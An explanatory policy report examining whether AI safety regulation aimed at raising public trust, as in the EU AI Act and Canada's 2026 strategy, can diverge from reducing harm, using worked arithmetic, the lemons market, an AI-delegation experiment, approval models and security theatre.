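# When Safety Rules Aim to Raise Trust Rather Than Reduce Risk

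## Trust and risk as two different goals for a safety rule

Safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to limit harm from products and services. The rules may set technical standards, require tests before a sale, oblige firms to warn their customers or ban a product. The usual reason for them is that fewer people will get hurt. Legislators sometimes also argue that people will trust a product, and therefore use it, if they know it has to meet safety rules. Governments now make this argument openly for artificial intelligence (AI). The two reasons can justify different rules.

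### From rules to trust to use

In the European Union the argument goes back at least to 2020, when the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, an early sketch of an EU law on AI, called building an "ecosystem of trust" a "policy objective in itself" that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, its press release, *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021), quoted Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager: "On Artificial Intelligence, trust is a must, not a nice to have." The purpose of the finished law, the AI Act of 2024, is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection against AI's harmful effects, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 1* page.

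The Government of Canada tied trust to AI use more bluntly in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), writing of its citizens, "To use it, they need to trust it," and calling trust the strategy's "north star". The strategy's eleven outcomes include raising the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and helping add 3% to gross domestic product. Protecting Canadians from AI risks is listed first but has no numerical target.

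The release that announced the strategy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026), groups its protective measures under building trust. They include stronger privacy law, new online safety rules for social media and chatbots, and public evaluations of AI models. Several could well reduce harm, but the government presents them as a way to increase confidence and, through it, adoption.

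The argument is that rules make AI more trustworthy, people notice and trust it more, they then use it more, and the economy gains. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, call this strategy "not unfounded". A government cannot order people to trust a technology, so the best it can do is signal that the technology deserves trust. They add that the signal can fail. The United Kingdom required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, hoping to earn trust through openness, but the reports seem only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies.

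The argument can also fail in the opposite way, which matters more here. Its last two steps can happen without the first. If people come to trust a product for reasons that have little to do with its safety, they will still use it more, and the economy may still gain for a while. A government that judges its policy by adoption would count this as a success.

### What the words mean

In this report, *trust* means a person's willingness to depend on a system or organisation when it could let them down. *Trustworthiness* means how well the system or organisation performs and behaves, whatever people think of it. Writers on the subject often don't keep the two separate. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychology, notes that many psychologists use "trustworthiness" for an impression in the user's mind, while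 ethicists tend to use it for a property of the system. Engineers can build a reliable system, but the review says they "cannot program trust". People form impressions quickly and from little evidence, so their impression of a system can differ from how well it performs.

*Reliance* is what people do, such as accepting an output without checking it, not what they say they feel, and it is a poor guide to trust. Everett and colleagues cite many cases of people who report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their minds by similar amounts after advice from either. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) points out that people may also use a system because it is convenient, because an employer requires it or because they have no alternative.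 The last reason is common in public services, because a citizen whose benefits office adopts an algorithm can rarely choose another office. The Canadian government would therefore learn little from an adoption rate of 60% about how far Canadians trust AI.

Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with trustworthiness. *Overtrust* is trust above the level that a system's trustworthiness warrants, and *undertrust* is trust below it. Overtrust leads people to accept wrong answers, hand over unsuitable tasks and disclose things they should have kept private, while undertrust leads them to go without help that would have done them good. Calibration is hard to maintain because trust and trustworthiness both change over time, as Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*. A software update can therefore turn well-placed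 trust into overtrust without any change in the user's opinion.

Nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether trust is calibrated. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes a large field experiment by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid on consent requests that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The requests gave people more information and more control, and people responded by allowing more use of their data. They may have understood the consequences better, or the appearance of control may have reassured them. The number of permissions is the same in both cases, so only evidence about what happens to the data and what people understood could show which explanation is right.

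Low trust does not prove undertrust, either. Laux and colleagues observe that groups with a history of discrimination can have good reason to doubt credentials that everyone else accepts. Irlenbusch adds that some people refuse AI on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity, and better performance figures would not address that concern.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers reject the phrase "trust in AI". They hold that trusting another party means expecting goodwill from it, or at least expecting it to respond to its obligations. Software has neither goodwill nor a sense of obligation, so people can only rely on it, as they rely on a chair. Kara, writing for an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, bases the distinction on betrayal, because a machine can fail us but not betray us. Estella (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*,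 reaches a similar conclusion by defining trust as the belief that someone will honour a commitment, which requires two persons.

The legal version of this objection is stronger. Angel (2026) argues in *The Legal Life of Trust* that when lawmakers treat trustworthiness as a property of the AI system, they draw attention away from the corporations behind it. Those corporations' power over users, and users' vulnerability to them, then become a merely technical matter.

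People do, however, talk about trusting AI. Everett and colleagues report a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". Even if such speech rests on a philosophical mistake, the attitude it expresses affects what people do, and policy aims at that attitude. This report therefore uses "trust" broadly, as Laux and colleagues do, to cover trust in systems as well as organisations, and leaves open whether a machine can deserve trust in the way a friend can. Angel's point still holds under this usage, because a rule may raise people's trust in a chatbot while the company that runs it behaves no better than before.

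### Counting the harm

The arithmetic behind a safety rule is short:

total harm = number of uses × harm per use

A rule that aims at trust affects how much people use a product, while a rule that aims at safety usually affects the harm per use. In an invented example, people use a product a million times a year, and it causes 100 injuries. A new rule cuts the harm per use by 20%, to 80 injuries per million uses, but it also reassures the public, and use grows by 50%, to 1.5 million. The product now causes 120 injuries a year, 20% more than before (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), even though each use is safer.

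If a rule cuts harm per use by a share *r*, total harm rises once use grows by more than *r* / (1 − *r*). For example, 25% growth in use cancels out a 20% cut, and a doubling cancels out a 50% cut. If a rule only reassures people, any growth in use adds to total harm.

The rule can still be worthwhile if total harm rises, because the extra uses also bring benefits. Suppose each use is worth $10 to the user and each injury costs $20,000. Before the rule, the product yields $10 million in benefits and $2 million in harm. Afterwards, it yields $15 million in benefits and $2.4 million in harm, so the net gain grows from $8 million to $12.6 million. The new uses may also replace something more dangerous. If nervous travellers switch from a dangerous road to a safer railway, railway injuries rise but total injuries fall. However, the people who benefit may not be the people who get hurt, and the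 net gain doesn't show how benefits and harms are distributed.

Harm per use depends on how often the product fails, how often users miss the failure, and how much damage a missed failure does. The calculations so far ignored the user's part in this. Suppose the rule in the example cuts failures by 20%, but users relax and catch only 30% of failures instead of 50%. The share they miss rises from 50% to 70%, a 40% increase, so harm per use rises by 12% (0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12) even though the product has improved. With 50% more use, total harm rises by 68%. The public would still be better off than before the rule at $20,000 an injury, but worse off at $100,000. The case for a trust-building rule therefore depends on how dangerous the product is and how trust affects users' vigilance.

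### Three goals

A safety rule is *trust-aimed* if its stated purpose or measure of success is that people trust or adopt the product, and *risk-aimed* if that purpose or measure is less harm. Irlenbusch argues for a third possible goal, calibration, when he asks for rules that make reliance more warranted "rather than merely more frequent".

| Goal | What counts as success | What can also pass as success |
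|---|---|---|
| Raise trust | More people are willing to depend on the product, or more people use it | The product is no safer, but people feel better about it |
| Reduce harm | Fewer or less serious injuries, losses and violations of rights | The product is safer, but people avoid it and lose the benefit |
| Bring trust into line with trustworthiness | People rely on good products and hold back from poor ones | A bad product stays bad, and people correctly distrust it |

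Calibration is the best of the three goals for testing what users believe, but it cannot replace harm reduction. A person whom a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects gains nothing from an accurate opinion of the software, because the landlord is the one relying on it. Harm reduction is not enough on its own either. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), if nobody understands a perfectly safe system, people will either accept it blindly or reject it entirely.

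Most laws mix these goals, and the AI Act puts uptake and protection from harm in a single sentence. Scholars disagree about how far the Act aims to raise human trust. Estella quotes the Commission's wish to "increment trust in the use of artificial intelligence" as a main objective of the 2021 proposal. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) counters that the Act as passed has no explicit goal concerning human trust, only that of promoting trustworthy AI. That is a fair reading of the text, but a law that sets out to promote uptake is at least partly trust-aimed in the sense used here, even if it states no goal about people's attitudes.

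The Act's instruments also combine the two goals. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* describes a system in which an AI product's risk category determines which proxies for trustworthiness it receives. High-risk systems, for instance, must meet EU legal requirements meant to limit harm, and they bear the CE marking, which indicates to buyers and authorities that they have met them.

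Mixing the goals is not in itself a mistake. *Regulation and Trust* (Rangoni, Levi-Faur and Verhoest, 2026) sorts the interactions between regulation and trust into five types, from undermining to reinforcing, and finds that the two often complement or even strengthen each other. If a rule makes a product safer and people learn of it, a government can meet all three goals at once. The difficulty comes when limited money, inspectors and legislative time force the government to choose among them.

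A trust goal may tilt that choice towards *visible measures*, meaning safety measures that an ordinary user can notice, such as a label, a seal or a notice. In the Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022), Hilary Sutcliffe, who directs a research initiative on trust in technology governance, reports that citizens trust governance most when they can see it working. Sutcliffe has in mind enforcement through penalties and published breaches, which can also prevent harm. But a regulator who must show rising trust has a motive to prefer measures the public will notice, and a better laboratory test procedure may prevent more accidents without the public hearing of it.

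Rules that aim to raise trust could also produce overtrust. Maggetti and Busuioc (2025), in *Worthy of Trust?*, warn that governments that try to maximise trust regardless of performance could create "manufactured trust", which is inflated trust that does not reflect the quality of the underlying system. They argue that public bodies using AI need a measure of "healthy skepticism" from citizens. Whether overtrust occurs depends on what people conclude from a seal or a label, and on whether they then stop checking.

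## The case for building public confidence through regulation

Distrust also harms people, including some of those who distrust. Economists, who usually say "confidence" where psychologists say "trust", have described markets in which low confidence leaves good products unsold, and banks that fail only because their customers expect them to. These arguments give governments a better reason to care about confidence than wanting an industry to grow.

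### Good products that nobody buys

George Akerlof set out the best-known argument in a 1970 article on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars. Suppose half of all used cars are good and half are lemons. A good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Both sides could gain from the sale of any car. But buyers can't tell which cars are good, so they will pay only the average value, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain on the market. Once buyers realize this, the price drops to $4,000.

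Nobody in this example is irrational. The buyers' trust is accurate for the cars as a group, yet too low for every good one.

A government could revive the trade with reassurance alone. If an advertising campaign convinced buyers that nine cars in ten were good, they would pay $9,400, and the owners of good cars would sell again. The total gain from trade would triple. But until they found out, buyers would be paying $9,400 for cars worth $7,000 on average. An honest inspection of every car would restore the same trade without that loss, because good cars would sell for $10,000 and lemons for $4,000.

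### An experiment with AI lemons

The market for AI systems is plausibly a market for lemons, since most users cannot judge a system's quality before they depend on it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose in such a market. Each of 330 participants recruited online faced 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin lesion was cancerous, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer alone or hand the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. Participants received a small payment for each correct answer.

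Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and participants did not know how many. Some saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score. That score was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, much as a poor product can do well on a published benchmark. A separate group of 30 people faced nine lemons and saw both the accuracy score and a data-quality score, so they could identify the one good system with certainty.

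The design implies these chances that a delegated decision would be correct:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Any system, picked at random | A system with a high accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

For someone who is right 55% of the time, the score turns delegation from a bad bet into a good one when there are six lemons, but delegation remains a bad bet when there are nine.

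Participants who saw only names overestimated the number of lemons when there were three, underestimated it when there were six or nine, and learned little over the 30 rounds. As a result, they delegated too little in the good market and too much in the bad ones.

The accuracy score changed which systems people picked but did not significantly change how often they delegated. It increased their correct answers by about 1.2 in every ten with three lemons and about 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

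People with full information delegated more than people who faced the same nine lemons but saw only names. Yet the fully informed group delegated only 57.7% of its decisions, even though a system that was right nine times in ten was available. Erlei and colleagues estimate that this lost the group around 20% of what full delegation would have earned. They suggest overconfidence, a wish for control and lingering distrust of AI as possible causes, but the experiment cannot separate them. Some participants may simply have liked doing the task.

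The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because prices were fixed and no seller could leave. Its lemons did worse than a coin toss and were worse than most weak products on sale. Still, it measures undertrust against a known standard, which opinion surveys cannot do. It also suggests that people need help telling which systems are good, because a campaign that only made everyone delegate more often would have helped people facing three lemons and hurt those facing six or nine.

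### How a regulator's veto produces information

Sellers will not reliably supply this information themselves, since they have reason to publish good results and hide bad ones. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models a regulator that obtains this information from firms and decides which products they may sell, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. The 2009 draft, *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, gives the mathematics.

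In the model, a product's true quality is a number between 0 and 1 that nobody knows. The firm has a private estimate that is better than the regulator's. Before it applies for approval, the firm can run up to two public tests, each of which costs money and ends in success or failure. The regulator then approves or rejects the product. The firm gains from selling any product, but the regulator wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above a standard.

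The firm estimates a product's quality as its share of successful trials. Suppose the firm's initial knowledge is equivalent to 2 successes in 6 trials, so it expects a quality of 2/6, or 0.333, and the regulator's standard is 0.35. If the firm applies without testing, the regulator will reject the product. One successful test raises the estimate to 3/7, or 0.429, and the product passes. If the first test fails, the estimate falls to 2/7, or 0.286, but a success in the second raises it to 3/8, or 0.375, which is also enough. A weaker product that starts at 1 success in 6 needs two successes in a row.

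Without the regulator, the firm would not test. Testing costs money, and on average it leaves the estimate unchanged. A one-in-three chance of 0.429 and a two-in-three chance of 0.286 average out at 0.333. The regulator's veto gives the firm a reason to test because an untested product now earns nothing. The firm and the regulator must also disagree about the standard. If the regulator accepted 0.33, the firm would apply at once, the regulator would approve, and buyers would learn nothing new.

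The test does not improve the product, but it reduces uncertainty about it. For a record of *a* successes in *n* trials, the variance of the quality estimate is:

variance = *a*(*n* − *a*) / (*n*²(*n* + 1))

This gives a variance of 0.0317 before the test, 0.0306 after a success and 0.0255 after a failure. The expected variance after the test is therefore 0.0272 (1/3 × 0.0306 + 2/3 × 0.0255), a fall of one-seventh. A surprising result can increase uncertainty, as a success would for the weaker product, but the average variance over the possible results is always lower than the variance before the test.

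The example ignores the fact that the regulator cannot see the firm's private record, so a firm with a weak product and one lucky test looks just like a firm with a better product. In the model, the regulator responds by rejecting some borderline applications at random, so it rejects some better products and still approves some weak ones.

At the next stage, buyers use one product at a time, learn from experience, and lose something whenever they abandon a product. Carpenter and colleagues find that buyers switch to a better product sooner when regulation has made its quality less uncertain, even if they don't mind risk. Buyers will even choose a tested product over an untested one with a slightly better initial reputation. Use of good products can therefore rise even if approval barely improves the average product on sale. Carpenter and colleagues conclude that some of the main benefits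 of safety regulation have "nothing to do with safety".

That last step is open to challenge. In many models of learning by trial, people prefer to try the more uncertain product, because they can keep it if it turns out well and drop it if it doesn't. The step is more plausible for buyers who dislike risk, as most people do when their health or savings are at stake. It also has some historical support in research by the economist Marc Law, cited by Carpenter and colleagues, which found that food regulation in American states was associated with higher consumption of the regulated foods. But those states did not require approval before sale, so the finding doesn't test the model directly.

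Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they do not count all the costs of regulation, and they do not claim to have made the case for an FDA for other products. Their model assumes that buyers see every test result at no cost and interpret it correctly. Real buyers may rely on biased information without noticing, and they will then switch just as readily to products that do them no good. The model also leaves out hidden dangers of the "exploding toaster" kind, which is its most serious gap when applied to a safety rule. Because it includes no injuries, it cannot show whether wider use would raise total harm.

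The public must also believe the regulator. If people suspect that firms have fooled the regulator or are colluding with it, regulation won't make them more confident. A distrusted regulator can still keep bad products off the market, so a strict approval rule does some good even if it reassures no one.

### When distrust is itself the danger

In the market for lemons, distrust keeps good products from being sold. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 article on bank runs and deposit insurance explained how distrust can also make a sound bank fail.

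Suppose 100 people each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and lends out the other $8,000 for ten years. If it has to sell the loans in a hurry, it will get only half their value. In an ordinary month a few depositors withdraw money, and the cash covers them. If all 100 come at once, the bank can raise only $6,000, so the first 60 people in the queue get their money and the last 40 get nothing.

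A rule that aims to raise trust can also reduce risk if people believe it. Bank depositors have reason to leave their money where it is if they expect others to do the same, and to withdraw it quickly if they expect a run. Either expectation makes itself true, even though the bank's loans are equally sound in both cases. If the government promises to repay every depositor, nobody gains by withdrawing early, so the run does not start and the government seldom has to pay. Defenders of security theatre, meaning visible measures that do little to stop an attack, make a similar point when they argue that fear itself does damage.

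Deposit insurance creates what economists call moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss. Insured depositors have no reason to ask what the bank does with their money. Suppose cautious lending would turn the $10,000 of deposits into $10,200, leaving $200 for the bank's owners, who have put in no money of their own. Reckless lending would produce either $12,000 or $7,000 with equal odds, which is a worse average of $9,500. But the owners would keep $2,000 if it went well and lose nothing if it went badly, so on average they would gain $1,000 and the insurer would pay out $1,500. Governments therefore inspect insured banks and make their owners put up capital.

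The bank-run argument applies only to a sound product that fails because people abandon it, and few AI harms fit that description. An AI tool that misreads a scan does so whether or not patients trust it, and a hiring system that screens out qualified women does not become fairer when applicants trust it.

Some AI systems fit part of this description. A medical system that learns from patient records will serve a group badly if most of its members refuse to share theirs, and its errors will then give them good reason to keep refusing. An AI flood warning saves lives only if residents trust it enough to act, so even an accurate one can fail. But nobody in these cases gains by being the first to leave, and the damage builds up over months or years. A government facing a bank run may have only hours to restore calm, whereas a health ministry has time to test the system and publish the results.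 If the state instead guaranteed users against losses from AI, it would create the same moral hazard as deposit insurance without the benefit of preventing a run.

### Distrust that goes too far

People can also distrust AI more than its performance warrants even when there is no panic. In *Behavioral Law & Policy of AI Trust*, the legal scholar Orly Lobel argues that policy should aim for the right amount of trust, and that people can trust AI too much or too little. Some treat algorithms as inherently superior to human judgement, which Lobel calls "algorithmic adoration". Others reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it outperform a person.

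Lobel's main example is an experiment in which physicians received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays. Humans wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system. Radiologists rated the same advice as lower in quality when it carried the AI label. Lobel therefore doubts the value of laws that require firms to tell people when they are dealing with AI, including the notice requirements in the then-draft EU AI Act. Such notices could make people insist on a human decision where the machine would have done better. Lobel wants governments to study these reactions, educate the public and improve the AI systems themselves.

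The X-ray experiment shows a bias in how radiologists rated advice. A lower rating does not necessarily lead to a worse diagnosis, and some of the advice was wrong, so a lower rating was sometimes right. But Lobel is still right that a government that worries only about overtrust will overlook people who turn down help they could have used, as the fully informed participants in the lemons experiment did.

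The researchers could call the participants' caution excessive only because they had set the system's accuracy themselves. Before an official could know whether distrust of an AI product on the open market needs correcting, someone would have to test the product's accuracy.

### What people say about AI laws, and what they do

Surveys offer more direct support for the claim that regulation builds confidence. In a survey of 3,513 UK residents, 72% said that laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort*, 2025). The institute, which studies data and AI, ran the survey with the Alan Turing Institute. The figure was 62% in their earlier survey, *How do people feel about AI* (2023).

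American polls from 2026 measured whether people want AI regulation and found strong demand for it. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% want more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% want less. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% think the government has done too little. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies.

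None of these polls shows that a law would change what people do. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries about privacy and trust. Many of them started without the laws they say would make them comfortable, since the British government had yet to propose an AI bill eighteen months after its election, as *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) points out. In the United States, Navigator Research finds that even AI's heaviest users want more regulation, so people can want rules for a product and still use it regularly.

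Organisations may behave differently from individuals because they answer for the mistakes of the systems they buy. Parker, who works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, cites a study of British family doctors in which a large majority saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. This is only a stated reason, but it is believable because the doctors could be sued. If regulation does increase the use of AI, the effect may appear in hospitals and police forces before it appears among home users of chatbots.

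The surveys are more useful as evidence of the kind of rule people want. In the 2025 survey, 88% said it was important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In a later poll of 1,928 UK adults that Parker describes, 89% agreed that companies should not release AI products until someone has proved them safe, even if this slows things down. Those respondents want regulators to be able to block products and require tests before sale, the two powers the regulator has in the approval model.

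### Tests that bad products can fail

Confidence built by regulation helps people when approval tells them something true about the product. How much it tells them depends on how many bad products the regulator turns away. Suppose a share *L* of the AI systems on offer are bad, and the regulator's test passes every good system and a share *b* of the bad ones. The chance that an approved system is good is then:

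(1 − *L*) / ((1 − *L*) + *bL*)

If six in ten systems are bad and a third of the bad ones pass a test, 67% of approved systems are good (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2)). If all the bad ones pass, the figure is 40%, the same as with no test, and a seal that firms can get without real testing comes close to this. Buyers who mistake such a seal for the stricter test will trust approved systems far more than they should, and opinion polls will show the same confidence as if the test were strict.

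A regulator needs a stricter test when more of the systems on the market are bad. With the accuracy rates from the lemons experiment, a person who is right 55% of the time should hand a decision to an approved system only if it has at least a 53% chance of being good. When six systems in ten are bad, the regulator can meet that condition while letting through as many as 58% of the bad ones. When nine in ten are bad, it can let through only about 10% of them, so it has to reject most of the products that firms submit. A government that measures its success by adoption will find it hard to support a regulator that rejects so many products.

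## How a trust goal changes which measures are chosen

A regulator who keeps bad products off the market gets little credit, because the public never sees those products. Most prevention goes unnoticed in this way. When a laboratory stops a batch of contaminated food, the people who would have eaten it never learn that they were in danger. Citizens can reward officials only for what they notice, so a regulator who needs their trust gains more from visible measures, even when hidden ones protect people better.

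In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security* (2008), the security technologist Bruce Schneier describes two ways a government can make people feel safer. It can make them safer and hope they notice, or it can reassure them without reducing the risk and hope they don't find out.

### Spending ten units

In an invented example, a regulator has a budget of 10 units to divide between a visible measure, such as a safety label, and a hidden one, such as laboratory testing. Each unit spent on labelling adds 3 points of public trust and removes 1 point of harm, while each unit spent on testing adds 0.5 points of trust and removes 4 points of harm. Suppose also that the public's trust is well calibrated at the start and that each point of harm removed justifies one more point of trust.

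| Goal | Units of labelling | Units of testing | Trust gained | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise trust | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Reduce harm | 0 | 10 | 5 | 40 |
| Keep trust calibrated | 6.4 | 3.6 | 21 | 21 |

A regulator who wants to raise trust spends the whole budget on labels. This leaves 30 points of harm that the same money could have removed, and the public trusts the product 20 points more than its safety justifies. A regulator who wants to reduce harm spends the whole budget on testing. People then trust the product 35 points less than its safety justifies, so some avoid it even though it has become much safer. A regulator who wants trust to match safety achieves that, but removes only about half the harm that testing alone would have removed.

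The calibrating regulator's choice depends on people's initial level of trust. If trust starts 20 points too low, spending the whole budget on labels makes it match the level of safety. If it starts 35 points too high, the whole budget should go to testing.

The conflict disappears if the visible measure also protects people better. A railing at a cliff edge, for example, is easy to see and stops people from falling. If each unit of the visible measure removed 5 points of harm instead of 1, spending everything on it would add 30 points of trust and remove 50 points of harm. All three regulators would choose it. The calibrating regulator would do so because trust would lag behind safety whatever it bought, and the visible measure leaves the smallest gap.

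The example also assumes that the public never hears about the harm that remains, which is often false. In the 1990s, mad cow disease, contaminated blood in France and dioxin in Belgian animal feed all damaged Europeans' trust in their regulators. Suppose news of accidents lowers trust by 0.9 points for each point of remaining harm. A unit of labelling then adds 3.9 points of trust (3 + 0.9), and a unit of testing adds 4.1 (0.5 + 4 × 0.9). Even a regulator who cares only about trust will now choose testing, and will do so whenever each point of harm lowers trust by more than about 0.83 points. A trust goal therefore does the most damage where the public is least likely to hear about failures.

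### Harm that nobody traces

Schneier says people notice whether a measure works when they have enough good and bad examples to draw a conclusion from and emotion does not cloud the issue too much. If a burglar alarm is worthless, people soon find out, because burglaries are common and the police count them. But if no attack happened before or after the government installed a national antiterrorism system, nobody can tell whether it did anything.

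Regulators often face the same problem. Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues (2024) point out in *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* that people treat harms and scandals as regulatory failures but can seldom observe the harm a regulator has prevented. Some failures are also hard to see. For example, an applicant rejected by faulty hiring software will rarely learn why, so the regulator usually loses no trust over it.

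Politicians have even less reason to guard against rare disasters, because they may leave office before one happens. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes Posner's argument that politicians with limited terms "are likely to discount low risk disaster possibilities steeply". Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, and a precaution would halve that. Over a four-year term, the precaution lowers the chance of disaster from 3.9% to 2.0%. In about 98 terms out of 100, the politician's record would look the same with or without it, except for the cost. The paper also argues that voters are unlikely to correct this, since people who haven't experienced an unlikely event may decide that it doesn't deserve their attention.

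Officials may have the same weakness. The Mercatus Center's *Behavioral economics and biased regulators* argues that short-sighted regulators will favour measurable activity while they are in office over policies that pay off later. The argument is based on psychology, not on records of what regulators did, and it applies even to officials who sincerely believe that a busy year was a good one.

### Symbolic reassurance

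The American political scientist Murray Edelman offered a more political explanation in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). Edelman asked why the public so often seemed content with regulatory laws that did little for it. Many people felt threatened by large companies and wanted protection, but unlike the companies, they were not organised, had little information and had no precise demand.

In Edelman's account, a strongly worded law and a new agency gave the public symbolic reassurance, and people stopped paying attention. The companies, which were organised, kept paying attention and won tangible benefits through favourable decisions on matters that affected their profits.

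In the budget example, labels use up money that could have gone to testing. In Edelman's account, reassurance also weakens the demand for testing, because people who believe that someone has dealt with a problem stop pressing for action. The regulator may then have less political support for testing the following year.

Edelman's account is hard to test from public opinion alone, because people also stop complaining when a law works. To tell whether a quiet public has been protected or only reassured, a researcher would have to find out who gained from the agency's decisions and whether the harm fell.

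### Security theatre and its defence

Schneier coined the term "security theatre" and has often criticised the practice as a waste, but his *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007) defends some of it.

Schneier's main example is a bracelet that a hospital put on newborn babies, with a radio tag that set off an alarm if anyone carried the baby through the maternity ward's doors. About 233 infants had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, or roughly 11 a year. With about 4 million births a year, a baby's chance of abduction was 1 in 375,000, and he notes that the current risk was lower still. The infant mortality rate was 1 in 145, some 2,600 times higher. He concludes that the bracelets mainly served to reassure mothers when staff took their babies away for tests.

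These figures show that abduction is rare, but they don't show that the bracelets are useless. At an invented price of $5 a baby, bracelets for every American newborn would cost $20 million a year. If they prevented all 11 abductions, each prevented abduction would cost about $1.8 million, which many people would consider reasonable. Schneier calls the bracelets low-cost but gives neither their price nor the number of abductions they prevent, so they could be cheap protection as well as theatre.

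Schneier's other cases are clearer. Tamper-resistant packaging for medicines spread in the 1980s after widely reported poisonings, although a poisoner could still push a syringe through the seal. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the National Guard troops posted at American airports had no bullets in their guns. Schneier still thinks posting them was probably right, because it reassured nervous people that they could fly.

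Schneier defends security theatre when people feel less safe than they are, because it can bring the feeling closer to the facts and so improve their decisions. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater* (Glaskowsky, 2008) gives the example of travellers who avoid flying even when it is safer than the alternatives. In the budget example, these are the people who start with too little trust. But Schneier also says that theatre is a bad trade-off most of the time, and that politicians and companies usually use it to avoid the hard work of making people safer.

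Hospitals and companies also have a legal reason to prefer visible measures. If someone abducts a baby from a ward without security bracelets, the hospital can show the jury how rare abductions are, but the mother's testimony may outweigh the statistics. Schneier therefore counts the bracelets as real protection against lawsuits, whether or not they prevent abductions.

Glaskowsky reports an audience member's objection at one of Schneier's talks that people may go on feeling safe after the danger has grown. Suppose the bracelets are pure theatre and bring mothers' fears down to exactly the right level. If abductions then become ten times as common, the mothers will feel no less safe, because the bracelets will look the same. Theatre can put trust at the right level for a time, but it can't adjust trust when the danger changes. If the hospital published its abduction rate, mothers would have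 a reason to worry again.

People would eventually hear about a tenfold rise from the families of victims, since it would mean more than 100 abductions a year. With a rarer danger, they might not find out about such a rise for decades.

Reassurance also lasts because people stop noticing where it comes from. While Schneier was telling the same audience about poisoned medicines and the packaging that followed, he opened a bottle of water with a tamper-evident cap. When Glaskowsky pointed this out, Schneier agreed that he hadn't noticed the connection.

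### Paying to remove a danger that does not exist

In *Trouble in Happyville*, the economist Paul Portney (1992) used a thought experiment to ask how much a government should spend to calm a mistaken fear. The drinking water of Happyville, a town of 1,000 adults, contains a natural substance that every resident suspects of causing cancer. Each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. The town's Director of Environmental Protection has asked the world's ten best risk assessors, including several who work for an activist group, to test the substance. All ten find no sign that it causes cancer, even at much higher doses. The Director has explained this repeatedly and well, but the residents distrust all officials and remain frightened.

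Portney asks whether the yearly benefit of removing the substance is $1 million, zero or something in between. He then supposes that a company put the substance in the water and is being sued, and asks whether readers who answered $1 million would also make the company pay $1 million a year in damages. He invites readers to send in their verdicts but gives none of his own. The lawsuit is a problem for anyone who counts the residents' willingness to pay as the full benefit, because the company would then owe $1 million a year for a disease it did not cause.

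Some real cases come close to Happyville. In 2019, Swiss chemists found pesticide residues in the drinking water of 170,000 people, and readers of one newspaper posted 1,000 angry comments. Michael Siegrist, who studies risk perception, agrees in Horizons' *Unfounded fears only disappear after one or two generations* (2019) that the amounts were harmless and says that laypeople pay no attention to the dose. High Country News describes Woods Cross, Utah, where the tap water contained traces of the chemical PCE below the federal limit. A large majority of residents were willing to pay $6 to $15 more a month for a filtration system, and the city administrator wanted to be able to tell them, "We don't have anything in our water". However, a legal limit is weaker evidence of safety than the judgment of Portney's ten experts, because it does not establish that smaller amounts are harmless.

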